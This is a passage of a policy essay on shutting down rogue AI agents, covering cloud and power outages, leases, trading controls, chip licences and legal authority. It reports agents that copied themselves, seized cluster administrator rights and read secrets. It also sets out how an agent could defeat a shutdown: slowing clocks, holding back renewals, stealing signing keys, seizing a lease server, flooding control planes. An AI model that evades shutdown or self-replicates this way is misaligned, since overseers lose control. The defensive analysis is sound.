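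One command had in effect isolated an entire company's machines within moments. Responders to an AI incident might want to do the same, but they would also want to keep their own access. Facebook's engineers could not have sent the machines any further orders or checked what they were doing. A company that plans to cut its own network in an emergency should first make sure it can manage its machines without using the same connections.

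Without the bug, the blocking tool would have rejected the command because it disconnected every data centre. A working tool would presumably reject a deliberate shutdown for the same reason, unless the company had already given responders a way to override it.

A congested network can also slow responders, even if it hasn't failed completely. Google's *An update on Sunday's service disruption* describes an earlier outage in which engineers noticed the problem within seconds and soon found the cause. But their corrections had to cross the congested network they were trying to fix, and the repair took far longer than the few minutes they aimed for. An agent that flooded a network with traffic could slow responders in the same way, which is another reason to send stop orders over a separate connection.

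### The deletion of UniSuper's private cloud

In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) says that Google's staff left one field blank when they set up the private cloud in early 2023. The software filled in a one-year term and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning, because Google's systems send one only when a customer requests a deletion.

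UniSuper had kept duplicates in two places to protect itself against an outage, and the deletion removed both. During the outage, UniSuper (2024) called these places "two geographies" in a joint statement with Google, but Google later said they were two zones, which are separate groups of data centres within one region. Google's later version is probably accurate, because it followed a full internal review and UniSuper's page now refers readers to it.

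A provider can remove a system from several sites without the customer's help, which is encouraging for a shutdown. Duplicates do not protect a deployment from its provider if they belong to the same subscription. An agent that had taken over the customer's account might be unable to prevent the deletion.

But the deletion did not reach UniSuper's other private clouds, its backups in a different Google storage service in the same region, or its backups with another provider. UniSuper and Google worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the system, which included hundreds of virtual machines, from these backups. Someone with a copy of a model's weights at a second provider could restore a deleted deployment in the same way, and probably faster, because replicas of a model are all alike.

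Deliberate deletion may also be slower than this accident suggests. Google says its services protect customers with advance notice, human checks and "soft delete", which keeps deleted data recoverable for a time. These are good safeguards against mistakes, but in an emergency a provider would do better to suspend the machines first and deal with the stored data later.

### Cutting the electricity

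If every command fails, responders can try to cut the power. Data centres are better prepared for power cuts than almost any other kind of building, and two events in Virginia show how well those preparations work.

On 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a high-voltage transmission line. Automatic switches tried to reconnect the line several times, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than about 70 milliseconds. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that data centres using about 1,500 megawatts moved to backup power in response, although the utility had not disconnected any of them.

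Backup power usually comes in two stages. Batteries, or a heavy spinning flywheel at some sites, take over instantly and last long enough for generators to start. Many of the Virginia data centres also had equipment that counted voltage dips. After a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

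A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports that data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to their own generation after a line failed. It was the largest event of its kind that PJM had seen. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented the findings with the local utility, Dominion, whose load fell by 22 per cent. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

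In these events, utilities saw demand fall sharply, although the data centres had only switched to backup power. A utility that cut off a site running a rogue AI would see the same drop whether or not the replicas had stopped. To find out, someone would have to check a meter inside the building, downstream of the generators.

Data centres can also run on backup power for long periods without an emergency. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that the department asked East Coast sites to use backup power in July 2026 to free up electricity for air conditioning. Some AI data centres don't rely only on the grid. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, describes dozens of temporary gas turbines that power an expansion of the company's site.

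This evidence supports Colgan and colleagues' conclusion that cutting grid power, the last rung of their ladder, is a weak backstop. For a power cut to work, responders would have to disable the generators or stop their fuel, then disconnect the grid and wait for the batteries to run out. They would normally need the building's operator to cooperate, and an operator willing to do that could switch off the machines directly.

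Cutting power to a data centre can be hard even when everyone cooperates. When a fire destroyed one of the French company OVH's data centres in Strasbourg in March 2021, firefighters struggled to cut off the electricity. On-site generation can also endanger crews working on nearby power lines. Dominion found that one data centre fed power back into the broken line during the 2026 event, so a crew could not have assumed that the line was dead.

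Disconnecting many sites at once would affect their neighbours. In a 2026 incident, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts left the grid, and voltage rose. About a minute later, the high voltage caused others drawing 1,099 megawatts to leave. The grid operator, PJM, rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, so an operator can probably handle a cut of this size, especially with warning.

NERC is drafting rules that would require the owners and operators of large computing sites to register. That would give officials a list of people to call, which matters more in an emergency than being able to cut off a site's power. But the draft covers only sites of at least 50 megawatts, and a data centre with a small fraction of that power can run many replicas.

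### Which failures block an order and which delay it

Most of these failures would only delay a stop order. In the AWS outage and both Google outages, engineers restored the controls within hours, and commands sent in the meantime could get through late or on a second attempt. A delay of a few hours is bad if an agent is copying itself, but short compared with the eleven days OpenAI took to notice its agents' renewed activity.

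The chance that an unrelated outage would interfere with a stop order is also low. The AWS outage lasted about 14 hours, and the two Google outages about 12 hours in total. If each of three clouds had impaired controls for 14 hours a year, at random times, at least one would be impaired during about one emergency in 200. This supports Vermeer's view that existing controls are good enough when nothing is working against them.

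An agent could make such a failure much more likely. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, and an agent with similar access to a cloud account could delete the responders' accounts or flood the control plane with requests. The outages lasted only a few hours because engineers could reach the broken systems and nobody was undoing their repairs.

An order is blocked, not just delayed, when every route to a machine depends on something that has failed or that an opponent controls. Facebook came close to this but recovered because its own staff could enter the buildings. A customer that rents machines in another company's data centre can enter only if its contract allows it. Cutting the grid supply does not stop the machines until the generators run out of fuel. Revoking permissions cannot take effect in a region that has lost contact with the permissions service,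 although responders could still halt the machines there by other means.

Out-of-band access can let responders deliver a blocked stop order late, but only if that access doesn't depend on whatever has failed. Responders could prepare much of this access for AWS by following the company's own advice. AWS recommends creating an emergency administrator in advance, attaching all the necessary permissions, and locking the credentials in a vault. It warns against leaving the permissions until the emergency, since attaching them uses the control plane. Responders should also store the sign-in addresses for individual regions, which may work when the main one does not, and an offline list of every machine and its IP address, in case looking up machines by name stops working.

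An emergency administrator can get into the account but still needs the control plane to terminate a virtual machine. Responders therefore also need direct connections to the machines, and the phone numbers of people who can physically get to them. An attacker could exploit any of these routes. Facebook thought its strict security was worth the slower recovery, and an AI developer has even more reason to be strict, because the intruder could be its own agent. Rather than loosen security, the developer could approve a few people at each site in advance, so that they don't have to wait for permission in an emergency.

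An operator could test how much of this works by running harmless replicas on three clouds and ordering a stop while its responders are barred from the usual consoles, sign-in service and domain names. Meters inside the data centres would show when the accelerators went idle. If every site stopped within an hour, the clouds' ordinary controls, plus some independent routes to the machines, would probably be enough to stop systems running in known accounts. If some replicas kept running until responders regained their usual access, that would be a strong case for machines that stop unless they receive permission to continue.

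## Stopping without an order: leases, trading controls and chip licences

A stop order works only if it reaches the machine. Engineers can remove that dependence by letting a machine run only while it keeps receiving permission. Supporters of built-in shutdown see this as the surest way to stop a machine that nobody can reach. Opponents of a mandate worry that machines will stop when nothing is wrong, and people who trust existing controls doubt that operators need the extra mechanism. The main question is whether AI systems designed to stop when they lose contact or permission would stop by mistake too often.

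### Emergency stops in industry

Factories have used controls of this kind for decades. The safety instrumented systems that Feldgoise and colleagues mention have sensors, a computer and valves that are separate from the equipment that normally runs the plant. If the pressure in a vessel rises too high, the safety computer closes a fuel valve, whatever the main control system is doing. A spring usually pushes the valve shut, and only a constant supply of power or compressed air holds it open, so the valve closes without an order if a cable breaks.

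The separation failed in 2017, when intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant tried to reprogram the safety controllers. They were able to try because someone had left a physical key in the programming position. The default still worked, and the plant shut down when a built-in check found that the controllers' processors no longer agreed on their program.

For an AI system, separation means that the agent can't reach whatever stops it. Halting an agent through text on the web pages it reads lacks this separation, because the agent itself has to choose to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested this method with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. The best text halted an average of 47 per cent of the malicious agents that read it, but it also cut a harmless agent's success rate from 79 to 22 per cent.

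Engineers also have to decide in advance what state a machine should stop in. For a furnace, the safe state is usually "fuel off". The safe state is less obvious for an AI system that is driving a vehicle or halfway through changing a hospital's database. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, lists this among the difficulties of off-switches, since another system may have to take over critical tasks after a shutdown. Industrial machines offer a partial answer, as some cut the power at once while others bring their moving parts to rest first. An AI system could similarly get a minute to hand over its work, as long as something outside it enforces the deadline.

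A machine halted by an emergency stop also stays stopped when someone releases the red button, and a person has to restart it separately. An orchestrator, by contrast, replaces a failed replica automatically, so the replacement should start without permission to run and have to request it.

Finally, plants test their safety systems regularly, because a valve that has rusted open looks like one that works. Suppose a hidden fault appears at a rate of λ per year and staff test every T years. A fault then goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so the chance that the system fails when needed is about λT/2. If a valve sticks once in 50 years and staff test it annually, that chance is 1 per cent.

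Software changes much more often than valves do. If a routine update breaks a company's shutdown script about once a year, a yearly test would leave the script broken 37 per cent of the time. (The simple formula gives 50 per cent, but it is accurate only for small values.) A monthly test would cut this to about 4 per cent.

### How a lease guarantees a stop

Suppose an operator sends a stop order to a replica over a failing network and hears nothing back. The operator can't tell whether the replica stopped and its reply got lost, or the order got lost and the replica is still running. Asking for more confirmations doesn't solve this, because the last message in any exchange can also get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that can coordinate an attack only through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

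A lease avoids the problem because the operator can stop a replica without sending it a message. The replica has permission to run for a fixed period and must get a renewal before it ends. The operator stops the replica by refusing to renew and waiting for the period to run out. Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent.

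The longest possible wait is easy to work out. Let L be the length of the lease, measured by a clock on the replica's machine, and suppose the clock gains or loses at most a fraction ρ of the true time. In the worst case the clock runs slow and counts only 1 − ρ minutes for each real minute. It therefore takes L/(1 − ρ) real minutes to count to L:

longest time from last renewal to stop = L/(1 − ρ) + shutdown time

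With a 10-minute lease and a clock error of 1 per cent, the first term is 10 minutes and 6 seconds. Ordinary computer clocks are much more accurate than that, so their error hardly matters unless the agent can tamper with them. Slowing the clock to half speed would stretch the lease to 20 minutes, and stopping it would make the lease last forever. The clock therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't alter it.

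The machine also has to start counting when it requests the renewal rather than when the answer arrives. Otherwise an agent could hold back a valid renewal, use it hours later and gain another ten minutes. That way, the operator knows the countdown began no later than the moment it last granted a renewal. Once the worst-case time has passed since that grant, every replica under the lease has stopped, including those the operator can't contact.

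In the earlier estimate, a prepared operator needed 15 minutes to stop the replicas on the slowest cloud. A 10-minute lease with a 5-minute shutdown takes about as long, so it saves no time when the cloud is working normally. A lease helps when the cloud's control plane is down. An outage like AWS's in October 2025 could delay a stop order by hours, but the replicas would still stop after their leases expired, as long as each machine could end the program by itself.

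How well a lease works depends on what enforces it. An agent with administrator rights on its virtual machine could delete a check that runs there. Software on the provider's physical server, outside the virtual machine, would be much harder for the agent to reach. A network gateway could also enforce a lease by dropping the traffic of any replica whose lease had expired, but this would isolate the replica without shutting it down. The cloud tokens described earlier work similarly, as leases on access.

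The server that issues leases needs the same protection. If the key for signing leases had been among the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July 2026, the agents could have renewed their own leases. A lease also works only on machines that enforce it, so an agent that copied its weights to a rented server could run there without one.

### What false stops would cost

A replica under a lease will sometimes stop because a renewal failed by accident. Suppose each attempt at renewal fails 1 per cent of the time, and a replica has time for three attempts just before its 10-minute lease runs out. If the failures are independent, all three attempts will fail in about one lease in a million. A replica needs about 52,560 leases a year, so 1,000 replicas need about 53 million and would have about 53 false stops a year.

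That is one false stop a week across the whole deployment, or about one every 19 years for a single replica. When a replica stops by mistake, others can take over its requests while a replacement starts. A fourth try would cut the rate across the deployment to about one false stop every two years.

But renewals don't fail independently. If the server that issues leases goes down for 20 minutes, every try fails and all 1,000 replicas stop. That one outage causes as many false stops as 19 years of random failures, all at once, leaving no replicas to take over. The replicas then all request new leases together, the kind of surge that delayed AWS's recovery. An estimate based on independent failures is therefore almost useless for predicting how often customers would lose the service.

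Operators can reduce this risk by having replicas start trying to renew halfway through a ten-minute lease, so that they keep running through any outage shorter than five minutes. A longer lease covers longer outages, but it also gives a dangerous agent more time to act. With a 24-hour lease, the chain of copies in Palisade's experiment could have grown by 26 before the lease ran out.

An operator could also run three lease servers on different clouds. If any one of them can renew a lease, the replicas stop by mistake only when all three fail, but an agent that took over one server could keep itself running even if the other two refused to renew. Requiring two of the three to approve each renewal is probably the best compromise, because a single outage would not stop the replicas and a break-in at one server would not be enough to keep them running.

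The harm done by a false stop also depends on what the system does. Stopping an internal hacking test for an hour does very little harm, and such tests may be where a stop matters most. Operators could introduce leases first for these tests and for agents that hold powerful credentials. Before a hospital's assistant was put on a lease, it would need a backup, perhaps an older model with no tools, which could safely run without a lease.

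### Knight Capital and the trading rules

Few industries have as much experience as share trading with automated systems that do damage faster than people can react. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The account below is based on the order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against the firm a year later.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a program the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched the old program on. When the market opened, the old program began sending orders without tracking how many had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and soon needed a rescue.

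Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and the old program began running on those too. Staff made the problem worse under pressure, which is a good argument for a stop that can be used before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

The account that held these trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting shares it owned and shares it owed. At the average rate at which those positions grew, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. An enforced limit works like a lease measured in money instead of time, because trading stops when the allowance runs out unless someone grants more.

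The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010 and still in force, already required brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. It also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. This is awkward for supporters of a legal duty for AI, because Knight lacked the control even though the rule required it. It suggests that a regulator needs to see a switch work before an accident, rather than rely on a certification.

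European rules go further. Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders at every exchange. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each order, and their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

A mistake at Citigroup in London shows how such controls perform. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to override a pop-up warning, but other controls automatically blocked $255 billion of the order, according to the British regulators. The rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

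Many exchanges also offer a control called cancel on disconnect, which works much like a lease. The trading firm's computer sends regular signals, and if they stop, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders. Because the control runs outside the firm, a fault in the firm's software can't disable it. But it wouldn't have helped Knight, whose servers stayed connected throughout.

The same weakness applies to leases for AI. A lease stops a system that loses contact, but a misbehaving system that stays in contact keeps getting renewals until someone refuses them. With automatic renewal, OpenAI's agents would have received more than 1,600 ten-minute leases between regaining internet access in July and setting off the alert that got them stopped. Operators can partly fix this by making renewal depend on evidence, such as a recent all-clear from a monitor or a person's daily approval. The system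 then stops if the monitoring breaks or nobody checks.

Trading is easier to stop than AI agents. Every order passes through an exchange, which can block it, while AI agents act through thousands of services. Cancelling an unexecuted order is also nearly always safe, though it doesn't undo trades already made. Knight still had to sell billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares after its servers had stopped.

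### How a chip licence would work

Software leases don't work in case C, where the weights run on hardware outside the operator's control, because whoever runs the weights can leave out the lease check. Some researchers therefore want to put the check in the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any stop signal. The only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely is therefore a licence that expires.

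*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed adding a security module to every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its internal software was up to date and it had a current operating licence, if the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a more detailed design. Instead of one module, the chip would contain thousands of tiny "security blocks", each controlling a small but necessary part of its work. Each block would go through these steps:

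1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number that it will use only once.
3. The chip's owner sends the number to the authoriser, the body that grants licences.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits, and adds to its allowance.
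6. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, since each request contains a different number. With thousands of blocks on the chip, an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

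Petrie's allowance counts operations, so there is no clock for an attacker to slow down. But an allowance meant to last one day at full speed would last ten days on a chip running at a tenth of that speed. Responders who stopped issuing licences would know how much more computing the chips could do, but not when they would stop.

In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block renews its licence twice a day, so the authoriser would have to issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the connection failed for long enough, the chips would stop, repeating the shared outage problem on a much larger scale. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

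Licences of that length are too slow for an agent that copies itself every hour. They would work better as a backstop to a short software lease. The lease would stop the replicas in known accounts within minutes, and the chip licence would eventually stop those that nobody had found.

Even then, the authoriser would need to know which chips to cut off. A licence covers a chip, whatever program is running on it. If an agent breaks into a university's server, the university will keep renewing the licence, unaware that the agent is there. The authoriser could refuse licences to everyone, but that would stop every licensed AI chip in the world to shut down one system. Chip licences are therefore most useful against stolen chips and owners who won't cooperate, and much less useful against an agent running undetected on an honest owner's machine.

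### What exists and what is still theoretical

Parts of the technology are in everyday use. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses them to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. According to Ansari, Intel sells a product that unlocks features on its chips for paying customers. RAND has described a similar scheme in which an AI chip would drop to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired.

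Nobody has built a working off-switch of the kind Petrie describes. Ansari's 2026 survey of hardware mechanisms places hardware off-switches in the second-lowest of its four categories of readiness, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a prototype. The survey compares three designs for the metering that a licence would rely on:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness | Most suitable use |
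|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of blocks each control a small function | Little room in each block for defences against physical attack | Chips that may fall into the wrong hands |
| Guarantee processor | One sealed processor checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip | A single point of failure; may slow the chip | International agreements |
| Existing counters | The chip's own performance counters enforce a limit | Internal software can reach the counters, which were built for debugging | Domestic rules with cooperative providers |

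Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that has to withstand attack. Someone with physical access to the chip can measure its power use to learn its secrets, or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check. Payment cards need much extra circuitry to resist these attacks. Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip, so there are none to learn from its power use, but an attacker could still disturb the voltage to make it skip a check.

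An AI agent acting alone could not physically tamper with a chip. Unless it persuaded or paid someone to do so, it would have to attack the chip's software or steal the authoriser's keys. Ansari thinks current techniques, such as accepting only signed internal software, can in principle deal with software attacks. A chip licence might therefore be secure enough against a rogue agent years before it could withstand a hostile state.

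CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chip licensing, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the chips in use had it. If the work began now, licences would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compares such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. This is a strong objection to a secret switch or one that a single key can operate. It is weaker against an openly documented licence that several parties must approve, although that would still add a way for chips to fail.

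Nvidia has done more to locate chips than to stop them. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025 as an optional service, reports on the chips in a customer's data centres. Nvidia says the program that collects the data is read-only, so it can't change anything on the machine. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that the US Commerce Department can check where their chips are. Responders could use such location data to look for a rogue system, but they would still need someone else to switch the machines off.

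Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been smuggled. The chip industry's trade association called its location-tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia staff privately told one of the bill's supporters that they could do it. In November the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June, states that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch. It also exempts chips in the United States, where many of the largest AI deployments run.

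### Chips already sold and the people with the keys

Petrie's blocks must be built into a chip when it is made, so they can't control chips already in use. CNAS suggests that an update to a chip's internal software could add an early form of licence to exported chips. But an owner could refuse the update, unless the chip was already built to stop working without it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that remote shutdown probably needs chips hardened at the factory. For other chips, it falls back on unplugging them and using cameras, inspections or power readings to confirm that they are off.

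Chips sold before licences began would gradually matter less. If the number of AI chips in the world doubled every year, they would make up about 6 per cent of the total after four years. That would still be millions of chips, more than enough for a system trying to avoid shutdown. CNAS proposes licences mainly for data-centre chips, so small models could still run on ordinary laptops.

Whoever held the signing keys would have great power over other countries' computing. A thief who copied them could approve any chip indefinitely. Petrie builds the public keys into the circuits to prevent tampering, so presumably nobody could replace them after a theft either. If all copies of the signing keys were destroyed, the chips would stop for good. To address these risks, Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent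 parties to sign.

Choosing those parties is harder than the engineering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how governments or international bodies could use licences to pause AI development. If ten governments had to approve every renewal, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one approval were enough, all ten would have to refuse to shut the chips down. A majority rule avoids both extremes. Ansari mentions proposals for one but finds that nobody has designed it in detail. He rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many countries won't accept a switch that a few chip-producing states control.

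Software leases face none of these obstacles, since a single operator can adopt them for its own deployment without permission. An operator could test them by running a few hundred replicas under 10-minute leases for a year and counting the false stops, including those caused by shared outages. During the year, testers would cut off the lease servers several times without warning, while an agent with administrator rights inside its virtual machine tried to keep itself running. If power meters showed that every replica stopped within 15 minutes each time, and customers rarely noticed a false stop, there would be little reason to run powerful agents without a lease. If the agent got around the lease, or outages kept taking the service down, stopping by default would have to wait for better hardware.

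## Legal authority across providers and countries

A lease stops replicas only if their operator chose to use one. If an operator without leases refuses to stop its deployment, or has lost control of its accounts, somebody else has to get every host to switch the machines off. Vermeer's confidence in local controls depends on hosts cooperating. Colgan and colleagues doubt that American officials could force an unwilling host to act in time, and supporters of a legal duty want to give officials that power. The disagreement is about whether anyone can already lawfully order every host to stop, and do so quickly enough.

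The authority to shut down an AI system can come from the operator's contracts, from a host's right to suspend a customer, or from a court or government. Contract rights work in minutes and apply wherever the operator rents machines. Courts and governments can overrule a company that refuses, but their orders mostly bind only people and companies within their jurisdiction.

### What contracts allow

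An operator can end its own jobs without anyone's permission. On a rented cloud it gives the command itself, and in a colocation building it can ask the staff to unplug machines it owns.

The host can also act against the operator's wishes. AWS's customer agreement lets AWS suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's activity poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else. Google Cloud's terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy, but Google can suspend immediately if the activity could harm its services or other customers, or if the law requires it. AWS's wording more clearly covers an agent attacking a hospital that has no Google account, though Google could probably find grounds for suspension too.

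These terms allow the host to suspend a customer but don't require it to. A host may lose millions in revenue if it suspends a large customer by mistake, and it may owe the agent's victims nothing if it hesitates. Colgan and colleagues expect some developers to hold back for commercial or legal reasons, and hosts could do the same.

Contracts give the operator no authority over machines it has never rented. In case B, where an agent has broken into a stranger's server, the operator can't lawfully break in to delete the replica. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it a crime to damage someone else's computer without authorisation, and neither has an exception for people deleting their own program. The operator has to ask the server's owner, or find a court or police force that will act.

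### Orders from American courts

American courts can move quickly when the applicant has prepared the papers. On 22 February 2010, Microsoft filed a sealed complaint against 27 unnamed people who ran the Waledac botnet, and that same day a federal judge in Virginia ordered 277 of the botnet's domain names cut off. Microsoft has used the method many times since, including against Trickbot.

The order Microsoft obtained is a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that it will probably win the case and would suffer immediate harm that money can't repair. Microsoft's claims have included hacking, misuse of its trademarks and trespass on its customers' computers.

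One problem with applying this to an AI agent is finding somebody to sue. American hacking law applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer, and an agent is not a legal person. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and nobody had meant it to, the hospital might have to sue the company running the agent for negligence instead. Negligence claims are slower, though a judge could still grant an emergency order while the case went on.

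A restraining order binds only the defendant and people working with the defendant, so it doesn't bind a cloud company that merely rents out machines. Applicants get around this with the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets a court require outsiders to help carry out its orders if the burden is reasonable. Apple fought such an order in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write new software to unlock a dead attacker's phone. Suspending an account is far less work, so a court would probably require it.

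Stolen weights (case C) may come under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, because developers keep the weights of closed models secret. In extraordinary circumstances, the Act lets a judge have officers seize property without warning to stop a trade secret from spreading. The judge must then hold a hearing within seven days. But the Act allows a seizure only from someone who took the secret improperly or conspired to, so a judge may not be able to order one against an innocent hosting company.

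Until 2016, a US federal judge could generally approve searches only within the judge's own district, which made it impractical to clean up hijacked computers across the country. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, lets prosecutors get a warrant from one judge for remote searches in many districts. The amendment applies if someone has used technology to conceal where the computers are, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. In April 2021, the FBI used such a warrant to delete programs that intruders had installed on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers, without asking the owners first.

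Such a warrant would suit footholds like those OpenAI's agents left in other people's accounts. But a judge needs probable cause to believe that a crime was committed, and it is again uncertain whether one was if no human intended the break-in. The warrant also has no force abroad, so FBI agents who deleted files from a server in Germany could be breaking German law.

### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

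Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut a system down in the United States is through the courts. They find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a system's electricity fast enough. They also doubt that officials have the legal power to force network companies to disconnect a site.

The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and grids to connect in an emergency, which is close to the opposite of what responders trying to shut down an AI system would want. Courts also read this power narrowly. *Court kills Trump's emergency coal order* (Frazier, 2026) reports that an appeals court called it "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" when striking down an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open. A later addition to the Act lets the secretary order emergency measures when an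 attack threatens the grid, but those measures are meant to keep the grid reliable.

However, the coal plant had stayed open for 468 days past its planned closing date by the time the court ruled. An official who stretched the law to cut off a data centre might also get away with it for long enough to matter, if the utility obeyed. Colgan and colleagues' finding concerns what officials can do within the law, and they accept that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They focus on a moderately dangerous system at a known address, where a utility's lawyers would probably want to see a valid order before the utility cut the power.

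### American emergency powers

The president has faster powers, but Congress wrote most of them with wars and foreign enemies in mind. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use the act to cut a foreign company off from American clouds, but it is poorly suited to a case where an American company's model misbehaves in an American data centre.

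Sponsors of the 2010 cybersecurity bill said the Communications Act of 1934 already gave the president broader power. The Act lets a president close radio stations in any national emergency, but wire communication facilities only during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as a wire communication facility.

Export control is the power Washington has actually used against an AI model. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. The essay suggests that an exception for widely distributed software might have let Anthropic avoid the order. Rozenshtein nevertheless calls the legal authority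 plausible.

An article in Transformer calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law under which American courts review agency actions. Techdirt reports that in Anthropic's other dispute with the government, a court in August threw out the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company as unlawful retaliation and also found that it violated the Act.

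Export control is fast, but it would make a poor kill switch because it governs who may receive a technology, not whether a machine may run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that the June order in theory still permitted American citizens to use the models. A rogue agent running in Virginia for an all-American staff might break no export rule. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that the government has no proportionate remedies to use instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would create some, but Congress has not passed it.

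### The European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's duties for these developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that defies it up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

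Withdrawing a product normally means ending its supply, while recalling it can include disabling copies that customers already have. The Act defines both terms for AI systems but not for the models inside them, so lawyers could argue about what the developer of a recalled model would have to switch off.

A bigger limitation is that the power is tied to the European market. It covers a developer that sells a model to Europeans, wherever the developer is based, but does not clearly cover replicas that run in Frankfurt and serve only customers in Asia. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so an internal test like OpenAI's in July would probably not be covered. The Commission would also send its demand to the developer, not to the company that owns the machines.

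Article 93 also sets no emergency timetable. The Commission can evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands anything, and it can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Commission may also learn of the problem late, because the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights.

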